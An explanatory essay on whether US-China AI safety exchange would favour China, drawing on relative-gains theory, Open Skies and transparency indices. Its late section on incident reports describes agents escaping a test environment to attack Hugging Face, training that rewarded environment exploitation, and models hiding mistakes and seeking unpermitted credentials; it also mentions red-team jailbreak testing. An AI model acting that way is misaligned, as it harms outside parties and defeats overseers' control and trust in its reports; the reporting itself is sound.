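# Would AI Safety Exchange with China Be One-Sided? Openness and Who Learns from Whom

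## What is the claim that AI safety exchange with China would be one-sided?

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials in both countries worry about what such models could do if people misused them or lost control of them. Common examples are attacks on infrastructure, help with making biological weapons, and software agents that break into computers without being told to. AI safety researchers try to measure and reduce these dangers. Because an accident or attack could cross borders, some researchers and officials want the two countries to share some of what they know. No joint agency exists for this, but the most ambitious proposal is to create a permanent one in which China and Western states (mainly the United States and Britain) would share AI safety information.

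One objection to a joint AI safety agency with China is that Western research is open and Chinese research is not, so China would learn more from the agency than it contributed. Others reply that Chinese developers give away their strongest models, that Chinese safety researchers also publish, and that the leading American companies now keep much of their work private.

Much of what the two sides might share concerns testing. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers who publish their results usually do so in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run. They usually don't release the training data. A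 developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still lose some of its advantage through distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's outputs, often to copy its abilities cheaply. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of doing this.

### The argument

The claim has no canonical text. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Western researchers publish their methods and results and talk about them freely.
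2. Chinese developers and officials disclose little, and the state limits what they may tell foreigners.
3. People bring these habits with them into a joint agency, so the Western members explain and the Chinese members listen.
4. Some of what the Western members explain also helps someone build a more powerful model, an effect known as capability spillover.
5. China therefore gains more than the West, and between rivals that gap matters even if both come away safer.

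The last step depends on relative gains, meaning how much one side benefits compared with its rival. Suppose two countries share a testing method and each avoids an accident. Both have gained, but if one of them also learns how to train a better model, a strategist who counts relative gains may still call the exchange a loss for the other. *America First Meets Safety First*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that American and Chinese interests diverge on this point, because they align on the extremes of catastrophe and abundance but conflict over how power is distributed in the wide range of outcomes between them.

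### Who makes it

Critics who base their case on Western openness itself are hard to find. Most of those who warn against exchange with China stress theft or bad faith. Semafor gathered senators' views in May 2026, shortly after President Trump's visit to Beijing. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and said, "I think there's the likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft." The senators did not split along party lines. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department officer, was open to talks but wanted to see the details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks.

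Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had already made this claim more fully in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). Their main example is the American company Westinghouse. In 2006 Beijing signed a cooperation agreement that put a Westinghouse reactor at the centre of China's nuclear programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical and design data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They also cite what they regard as broken promises on North Korean sanctions and on climate. From this record they predict that Beijing would offer to cooperate on AI safety in return for looser limits on American technology and data. They also predict that it would help write agreements that slow American firms while breaking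 those agreements itself.

The Westinghouse case is a fair warning about working alongside Chinese state firms, but it illustrates the openness argument poorly because the designs were proprietary. Theft threatens unpublished knowledge rather than papers that are free to download, so a company that keeps more secret has more to lose. Critics who fear theft are therefore worried about the closed part of Western AI.

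The charge that Chinese companies live off American work is closer to a complaint about openness. *The US-China AI war heats up*, a May 2026 essay in the Washington Examiner, says these companies have a "second-mover advantage" because they can "piggyback" on advanced American models and make them more efficient. This argument is about the commercial race, so anyone who applies it to a safety agency has to show that safety knowledge would also help Chinese companies compete.

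RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) supplies that link, and of the published statements it comes closest to the full claim. RAND, an American research organisation, judged in January 2025 that the United States "quite clearly leads" China on technical safety, and warned that help with safety could raise Chinese capability. It gave several routes:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce answers that people rate more highly. A developer can use it to instil whatever values it likes, including those of the Chinese Communist Party.
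- A test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks could double as material for training a model to carry them out.
- Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which would suit Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

RAND also worried that people would use a more reliable model for riskier jobs, including military ones, much as a driver with better brakes may go faster.

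Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) agree that cooperation can carry security risks, but they argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the size of the risk depends on the area. They too cite RLHF as a safety technique that also improves a model's performance. But RLHF makes a weak case against a joint agency, since Western researchers published the method years ago and Chinese developers already use it. The danger from cyber tests is more plausible, because testers have reason to keep the most revealing ones private.

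RAND still recommended that the United States hold talks with China on less technical matters such as risk management and incident reporting. It thought the United States could learn from these talks, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND's worry also depends on the United States being ahead, which is different from being open, because the side that is ahead has more to give away whether or not it publishes. RAND conceded that China's researchers would probably find most of the same techniques in time, but argued that a lead of even months could matter.

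Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the subject, accepts that knowledge would flow outward and sees this as the purpose of the talks. In May 2026 he said he did not think there would be discussions if China were leading the race. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the arrangement and "roll those out to the world". On this view, it is a success if China copies American safety practice, and the critics' third step is an objection only if China also gains capability in the process.

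### The counterclaim, and three meanings of "open"

Those who reject the claim point to what China already shares. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe China's models as "almost all open source" and explain this as a way to embed them in infrastructure at home and abroad. An American laboratory can download and study such a model without asking permission. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call but, according to AI Frontiers, also said Americans would benefit from its efficiencies. Chinese institutions publish safety work as well. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab reported tests of 18 large language models across seven areas of risk.

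Sharing from the United States to China has limits. On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

Another reply is that China's opacity is a reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that talking is how Washington gets "visibility into where China is going". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking whether Americans really want to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her point is a serious one for the critics because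 the less China publishes, the more Americans might learn from meetings, provided that the Chinese officials there are willing to share information.

The disagreement is partly about what "open" means. It can mean that researchers publish their papers, methods and test results, or that developers release their models' weights. It can also mean that outsiders can observe a society through its press, courts, legislature and former employees willing to talk, whether or not anyone intended to publish anything.

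A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing how it tested the model's safety. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, cites a count by Concordia, an organisation that follows Chinese AI safety, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. A foreign laboratory may therefore have a Chinese model's weights without knowing what its developer tested. Anthropic did the reverse with Mythos, telling the public what the model could do but withholding the model itself.

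Openness to observation is a separate matter. Three American senators can disagree about talks with China in front of a reporter, and foreigners can read what they said. But the Chinese government's account of the September 2026 summit was a single page with little detail, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Even with a free press, though, an American firm can keep its training methods secret.

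People usually call China closed because they cannot see into its companies and ministries, and open because they can download its AI models. Both descriptions can be right, but we cannot infer from either what a Chinese official would say in a meeting.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mostly its military uses. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. The two sides probably shared little technical knowledge. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made his restraint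 conditional on the other's.

Mythos revived the subject. After the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent announced that the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue. Chow noted that few details had emerged by July. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Washington was open to discussing shared risks in talks that weekend. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, later confirmed in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the two countries' teams had discussed AI during economic and trade consultations.

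A summit in Washington followed within days and produced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel through which each government could tell the other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares the official texts, which nearly match, except that the White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing used "AI". Neither text mentions a staff, a budget or a duty to hand anything over. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder whom AFP quotes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the channel.

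Bessent went further in November, when he told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the American side expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and The Straits Times carried the same statement. No other official remark comes as close to describing the kind of exchange that the critics have in mind. But this was an American expectation, and China's public summary did not list testing among the topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the same report, Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggested that the two sides might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Such an exchange would carry little risk of one-sidedness, though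 the two sides might not learn much from it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to address AI safety risks and said AI must stay under human control. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would take place, as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has explained how that would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

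Evidence for the forecast that Beijing would trade safety talks for technology is mixed so far. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips through data centres abroad. But in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent confirmed that Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, though he said they were ordering few. Beijing is also suspicious. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead.

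As of early December 2026, the presidents expect to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the November round of the dialogue. News reports from Shenzhen describe talks between leaders but no session of testing experts.

The two countries have a dialogue, in which delegations meet, talk and go home. A joint agency would be a much larger undertaking. It would employ people who worked together every day, and it would need rules about what each member had to hand over. MacCarthy and Schonander want the present talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without bargaining, though they allow that the talks could lead to something more structured. The nearest existing model is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies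 from a range of countries formed in November 2024. China was not among the initial members.

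## Does being more open mean gaining less from an exchange?

Chinese researchers can already read published American papers, so China would not gain access to them by joining a joint agency. An agency could give each side only what the other knows but has not published. Critics say that Western researchers publish almost everything and that China is secretive. If they are right, the West has little left to give away and China has a great deal, so the West should learn more from the exchange.

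This reasoning could fail if China stayed secretive inside the agency. It could also fail if the West knew so much more than China that the small share it leaves unpublished still amounted to more than China's unpublished knowledge. Simple arithmetic helps show how much each possibility matters.

### A formula and three invented cases

Nobody can count what a country knows about AI safety, so this formula is only an illustration:

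**A's gain = B's undisclosed knowledge × the share of it that B really discloses × the share of that which A can use**

The last term is A's absorptive capacity, its ability to find, read, understand and apply what others make available. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both sides can use everything they receive, they have no secrets in common, and every item is equally valuable. All the numbers are invented.

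Suppose the West and China each know 100 things, and the West has published 80 of its things while China has published 30. If both then disclose everything, China gains the 20 things the West had kept back, and the West gains the 70 China had kept back.

Suppose instead that the West has a large lead, knowing 200 things and publishing 120, while China knows 50 and publishes 15. The West is still twice as open, since it publishes 60% of what it knows while China publishes 30%. But a full exchange now gives China 80 things and the West 35.

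Finally, if the West and China again know the same amount, but China discloses only a tenth of what it had held back, the West gains 7 things and China still gains 20.

| Case | West's undisclosed stock | China's undisclosed stock | Share China discloses | West gains | China gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal knowledge | 20 | 70 | All | 70 | 20 |
| Western lead | 80 | 35 | All | 35 | 80 |
| China withholds | 20 | 70 | One tenth | 7 | 20 |

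The West is the more open side in every row but gains more in only one. The result depends on how much unpublished knowledge each side has and how much of it each side discloses. With the publication rates of the Western-lead case, China gains more from a full exchange only if the West knows more than 1.75 times as much as China does. When both sides know 100 things, the West gains less only if China discloses less than about 29% of its unpublished knowledge. To argue that the West would gain less, a critic therefore has to show that the West is far ahead or that China would cheat on a large scale, not just that the West publishes more.

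The result also depends on the simplifying assumptions. If Chinese researchers have already worked out half of the West's 20 secrets, they gain 10 rather than 20. And one secret may be worth more than fifty others, in which case the number of secrets is a poor measure of what each side gains.

China may well have benefited from Western papers for years, and a critic could argue that this should count when judging who gains from an exchange. But China will keep reading those papers whether or not anyone sets up an agency, and only publishing less would stop it.

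The critics are more convincing when they argue that, out of habit, Western members would talk while Chinese members listened. In the formula, this is a claim about the share each side discloses. The arithmetic partly supports it, because what a side gains depends entirely on what the other side discloses. China receives its 20 items whether it hands over 70 or 7, so it loses nothing in a single round by withholding, and it does better by withholding if it cares about staying ahead.

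If China withheld results, the West could retaliate by withholding its own, but only if it noticed. An American delegate who receives some test results from a Chinese laboratory may have no idea whether the laboratory has many more. A Chinese delegate who suspects an American company of withholding results can at least check its account against the American press. This is a real disadvantage for the West, but it arises because the West is easier to observe than China, and has little to do with how many papers Western researchers publish.

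### When a rival's larger gain is a reason to refuse

Both sides end up knowing more in all three cases. Any of them is a bad deal only if one cares about relative gains, meaning how much one side gains compared with the other. Political scientists spent several years around 1990 debating when states should care about this.

Liberal institutionalists held that international institutions can help states cooperate even though no world government enforces their promises. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood realism, the school that explains world politics by the competition for power and security. He argued that no world government protects states either, so a state has to worry about its partner gaining more as well as cheating. A partner that keeps every promise but gains more may still become a more dangerous rival.

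Grieco expressed this as a formula for a state's utility, U = V − k(W − V), where V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. As k rises, a deal that favours the partner becomes less attractive and eventually worse than no deal.

We can apply this formula to the invented cases. When the West has a large lead, it gains 35 and China gains 80, so the deal is worth 35 − 45k to the West, which turns negative once k passes about 0.78. When China withholds, the deal is worth 7 − 13k to the West and turns negative at about 0.54. But with equal knowledge and full disclosure, China gains less than the West. The deal is then worth 20 − 50k to China and turns negative at 0.4, so it would take less concern about relative gains for China to refuse this exchange than for the West to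 refuse either of the other two.

Grieco expected k to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, higher in security than in trade, and higher where a state can easily turn its gains into power. AI relations between the United States and China fit this description fairly well, which supports the critics' case.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that concern over relative gains hinders cooperation when there are only two states. It can turn an otherwise promising deal into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. He argued that this concern matters much less if the original situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, and less again as the number of states grows. Among many states, one that refuses every deal in which another gains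 more will fall behind those that accept such deals.

Snidal's result is less reassuring here than it first seems. A joint agency might have dozens of members, but two of them build most of the frontier models, and each would mainly watch the other. In terms of relative gains, this is close to the two-state case.

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, assumed that all states want to do well for themselves, rather than that some want absolute gains and others relative ones. In his model, their behaviour changes with whether force is a practical option. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, compares this to the way economists assume that all firms want profit and explain their different behaviour by whether they face perfect competition or have a monopoly. If a rival would lose little enough by fighting, it can use what it gains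 today to take something tomorrow, so its gain is a threat. If it would lose too much, the same gain is harmless and the two states can cooperate.

Powell's version is the most useful of the three for judging an AI exchange, because under it a critic who objects that China would learn more must also say what China could do with the knowledge, and to whom.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* adds that when two states divide a good, the gains are always relative. Its example is a dispute in which China keeps what it holds and India gets less than it wanted, whatever goodwill follows. Safety knowledge is different because a laboratory that explains how it stops a model from leaking dangerous instructions still knows how afterwards, and it may be safer if its rival knows too.

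This last point is missing from Grieco's formula, which counts a partner's larger gain only as a loss. Suppose that of the 80 things China learns in the Western-lead case, 10 would help it build a more powerful model and 70 would only help it prevent accidents. A strategist in Washington has reason to worry about the 10, but the 70 may protect Americans as well. The claim that an exchange would be one-sided therefore depends heavily on a factual question, which is how much real safety knowledge would help a country build more powerful models.

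### Open Skies, 1955

During the Cold War, the United States once offered to exchange information with a far more closed rival, and US officials privately expected their side to gain more.

In June 1955 an American advisory group, the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel, called for free overflights and mutual inspection of military installations. According to the editors' note in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference to the Department*, several of President Eisenhower's advisers then recommended these ideas to him. He presented them that July in Geneva, where he met the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Eisenhower's group had discussed the plan at length the evening before, and the diplomat Livingston Merchant recalled in the State Department's *July 20, 1955* (1955) that nobody argued against it.

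In a cable to Washington the same day, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reported that military advisers agreed "we would gain more information than would Soviets" (Dulles, 1955, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*). Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was enthusiastic. Dulles also hoped the offer would weaken the Soviet slogan "ban the bomb", and he asked that nobody in Washington reveal that it had been planned.

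*Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (Eisenhower, 1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments. Each would also let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. Eisenhower presented this as protection against surprise attack and a first step towards disarmament.

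The terms were the same for both countries, but the United States was already more open. Any visitor could already see much of what a Soviet pilot could have photographed in America, while large parts of the Soviet Union were closed to foreigners. The Soviet Union had published less about its geography, so it had more to reveal, like the side that has published less AI research in the equal-knowledge case.

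Nikita Khrushchev, the dominant figure in the Soviet leadership, turned the plan down within hours. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the plan would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave armaments as they were or even allow them to grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime.

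In that conversation Khrushchev spoke of intelligence gathering by both sides and did not complain that the Americans would learn more. His son gave a fuller explanation much later, in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. He wrote that Khrushchev was hiding weakness and worried that Western leaders who found out about it might decide to attack with nuclear weapons. Western negotiators assumed that the Soviet Union was hiding something dangerous. A son's memory is weaker evidence than a memorandum from the time, but it fits the American cable, since both governments seem to have expected the same side to learn more.

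Khrushchev did not reject every kind of inspection, but each government preferred the kind that suited it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told the Council a week after the speech that Khrushchev had asked him to accept a Soviet plan instead. It would have put inspectors at ports and airports to spot any forward movement of forces. Eisenhower said he would accept the Soviet plan if the Soviets accepted his, and got no reply.

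In December 1955 the United Nations General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to both the American plan and the Soviet ground inspection plan. But Premier Nikolai Bulganin declined aerial inspection again in February 1956, according to a chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. The Americans soon began using U-2 spy planes to photograph the Soviet Union without permission, and from 1960 both countries developed reconnaissance satellites. American Heritage's *Other Hand* argues that by leaving each other's satellites alone, the superpowers accepted the substance of Open Skies without signing it.

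This history applies only partly to AI. The council also confirmed that the plan excluded nuclear weapons designs, so each country would have learned where the other's bombers were but not how to build better ones. An AI safety exchange could not so easily rule out sharing knowledge that helps the other side build more capable AI.

Judging by Open Skies, though, Beijing should be the reluctant party if the West is the open side and the two know about equally much. There is a little evidence of this reluctance. American officials have spoken of exchanging testing practices, while China's public summary of the planned talks did not list testing. This evidence is weak because governments leave things out of public summaries for many reasons.

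### Why the inspected side may refuse

Khrushchev's fear of exposing weakness is an example of a more general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states keep paying for arms races, even when an agreement to stop would leave both better off, because inspectors also see things they did not come to see. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat, but inspectors could solve that problem.

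In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to be intrusive enough that the first state would probably get caught if it cheated, but limited enough that the second wouldn't rather use what it learned to attack or to win the arms race. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions. If even the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating reveals too much, no deal will work, however much both sides would save. If inspection revealed nothing of military use, the two could always find a deal, because the inspected state could safely allow full access.

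How much an inspection gives away depends on what else inspectors could learn at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a hypothetical state where the press is free and civilian firms run the sites to be inspected with one where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. The closed state would give away more in the same visit, which may reveal the condition of its economy, corruption in its government or dissent within its army.

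They conclude that the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union. Today's critics say much the same about China, but the US government during the Cold War drew the opposite lesson and favoured inspections, because they would reduce that disadvantage. The Soviet Union resisted them.

Secrecy can also mislead the other side. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had hidden the weapons and organised his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, so he had good reason to keep inspectors away from his bodyguards. Senior American officials took his behaviour as proof that he still had weapons. Similarly, if Chinese officials say little in a joint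 agency, the West should not rush to conclude that they are hiding a dangerous model, but it should not assume they are hiding nothing either.

Open societies have refused inspection too. Britain resisted it between the world wars because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere" in talks on intermediate-range missiles, but later decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had access to stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

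The two governments eventually reached an agreement with narrower inspections. The United States had proposed giving inspectors access to a single missile production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The Soviet leadership had come to believe that its generals were resisting inspection mainly to cover up waste and incompetence. But technology that makes it easier to check compliance can also make espionage more effective, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out.

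A joint AI agency would share methods and test results as well as carry out inspections, but its members would face a similar problem. A Chinese developer that explained how it tests a model might reveal how many advanced chips it has or how closely it works with the army. An American developer might reveal what its unreleased models can do. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that, other things being equal, China has more to fear because it is the more closed society. But if the most valuable secrets are in American laboratories, an American company could object to Chinese visitors for the same reason the Pentagon once objected to Soviet ones.

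## How open is Western frontier AI research today?

Western universities and institutes still publish most of their AI research, but companies build the most capable models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, covers 95 notable models released worldwide in 2025. Companies built 87 of them without academic partners, and universities built one. The critics' premise that Western research is open therefore has to be true of companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies share some of what they know, but the rest is far from open.

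### How researchers score the companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) provides the best measurement. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each tells the public about its main model. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted reports on themselves. Anthropic did not, so the researchers compiled one from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then dispute the results.

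The average score was 41 out of 100. Anthropic got 46, Google slightly less, OpenAI 35 and Meta about 30. IBM got 95, so a Western company can disclose nearly everything if it wants to, but IBM's models are small by frontier standards. IBM put the total cost of one of them at $10 million. Without IBM, the American companies averaged 36.5 and the two Chinese companies 29, a much narrower gap than one would expect from the critics' argument.

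Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points in the last year and Meta lost 29. These falls exaggerate the change, because the researchers rewrote most of the 100 indicators, made several stricter and left only nine unchanged. But some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. The 2025 edition was still in the news in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gave the same warning about the comparison. The models it covers are older than the edition itself and include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4.

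The scores by topic are more useful than the totals. This table converts the percentages that Wan and colleagues give into numbers of indicators:

| Topic (number of indicators) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and computing power (26) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Basic facts about the model (4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Risks and safeguards (10) | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
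| Rules for users and for the model's behaviour (9) | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic say almost nothing about how they build their models but a fair amount about the models' dangers. Meta does the opposite, and Google says little about either.

### Model weights and training methods

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the company's servers. Google does release the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, and Meta released the weights of Llama 4. Across the industry, API access was the most common kind of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 models that Stanford HAI counted.

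Some models are even harder to access. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it had approved. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in much the same way.

Companies guard training methods even more closely than weights. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source code were about equal. These figures include Chinese models, but Stanford HAI also names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time of their largest models. Chinese models seem to use less computing power than American ones, but Stanford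 HAI could not fully confirm this for recent years because the American developers don't report how much they use.

Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies disclose so little. Copyright owners are suing several companies over training data, and companies that have spent heavily on computing power may regard the details as a competitive advantage. Neither reason has much to do with China, and OpenAI keeps its training methods secret from Google just as it does from Alibaba.

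Nonprofit institutes are more open. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models as well as the weights. One Olmo model achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which Stanford HAI credits to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. These methods would be useful to a Chinese developer short of chips, who can read about them for free. So the West publishes knowledge that helps people build better models, though the leading companies now contribute little of it.

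### Safety evaluations

Closed companies publish more about safety than about anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, usually in a system card. They also reported how well their safeguards worked. By the standards of Wan and colleagues, Google and Meta did neither.

But someone who reads a result may still be unable to repeat the test. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun its risk evaluations, and none released the equivalent for tests of its safeguards. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

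Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is a good example of what such disclosures contain. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It described one narrow jailbreak in a single sentence, as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. A Chinese safety researcher can learn a lot from this about what to expect, but does not get the prompts that the testers tried, including those that nearly worked.

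Keeping some of this private makes sense, because a list of near-successful attacks would also help attackers. RAND also worries that cyber tests could be used as training material, and that concern applies mainly to the unpublished details.

Research on what happens inside models is more open. In March 2025 Anthropic published work that traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it. Outsiders can use the same methods on an open-weight model but cannot check Anthropic's findings, because they don't have Claude's weights. Google DeepMind avoided this problem in 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, a set of tools for looking inside models whose weights were already public.

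Governments and academics publish more freely than companies do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises what scientists know about AI risks and safeguards, and anyone can download it. Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the project. China nominated a member of the report's expert panel, two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Chinese experts commented on the report before publication. It contains much of the general knowledge that a joint agency might teach its members.

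### Incident reports

Companies have strong reasons to hide their own accidents, but in August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page account of a serious one. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On the day OpenAI published its account, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

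OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face breach were embarrassing. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype the company had never meant to release. Staff had seen models reach the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Any developer who trains agents can use that finding, including developers in China. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also got into other companies' systems.

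OpenAI still decided what outsiders could examine. It asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings from May and June. The Next Web also notes that European incident-reporting rules may not cover the prototype that caused most of the damage.

In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, models had hidden mistakes, sought credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to the public internet. OpenAI introduced a procedure for reporting such cases but stressed that it was voluntary. So outsiders can read a great deal about these failures, but they may have to wait months and cannot know how many others the company has not disclosed.

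Anthropic regularly publishes reports on how people misuse its models. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes cases from the September edition, including a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali and electronic warfare software in China. Anthropic says it publishes these cases to help governments and other developers spot similar threats. The index scores Google and Meta lower than OpenAI and Anthropic on monitoring after release, which includes incident reporting.

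### Safety policies

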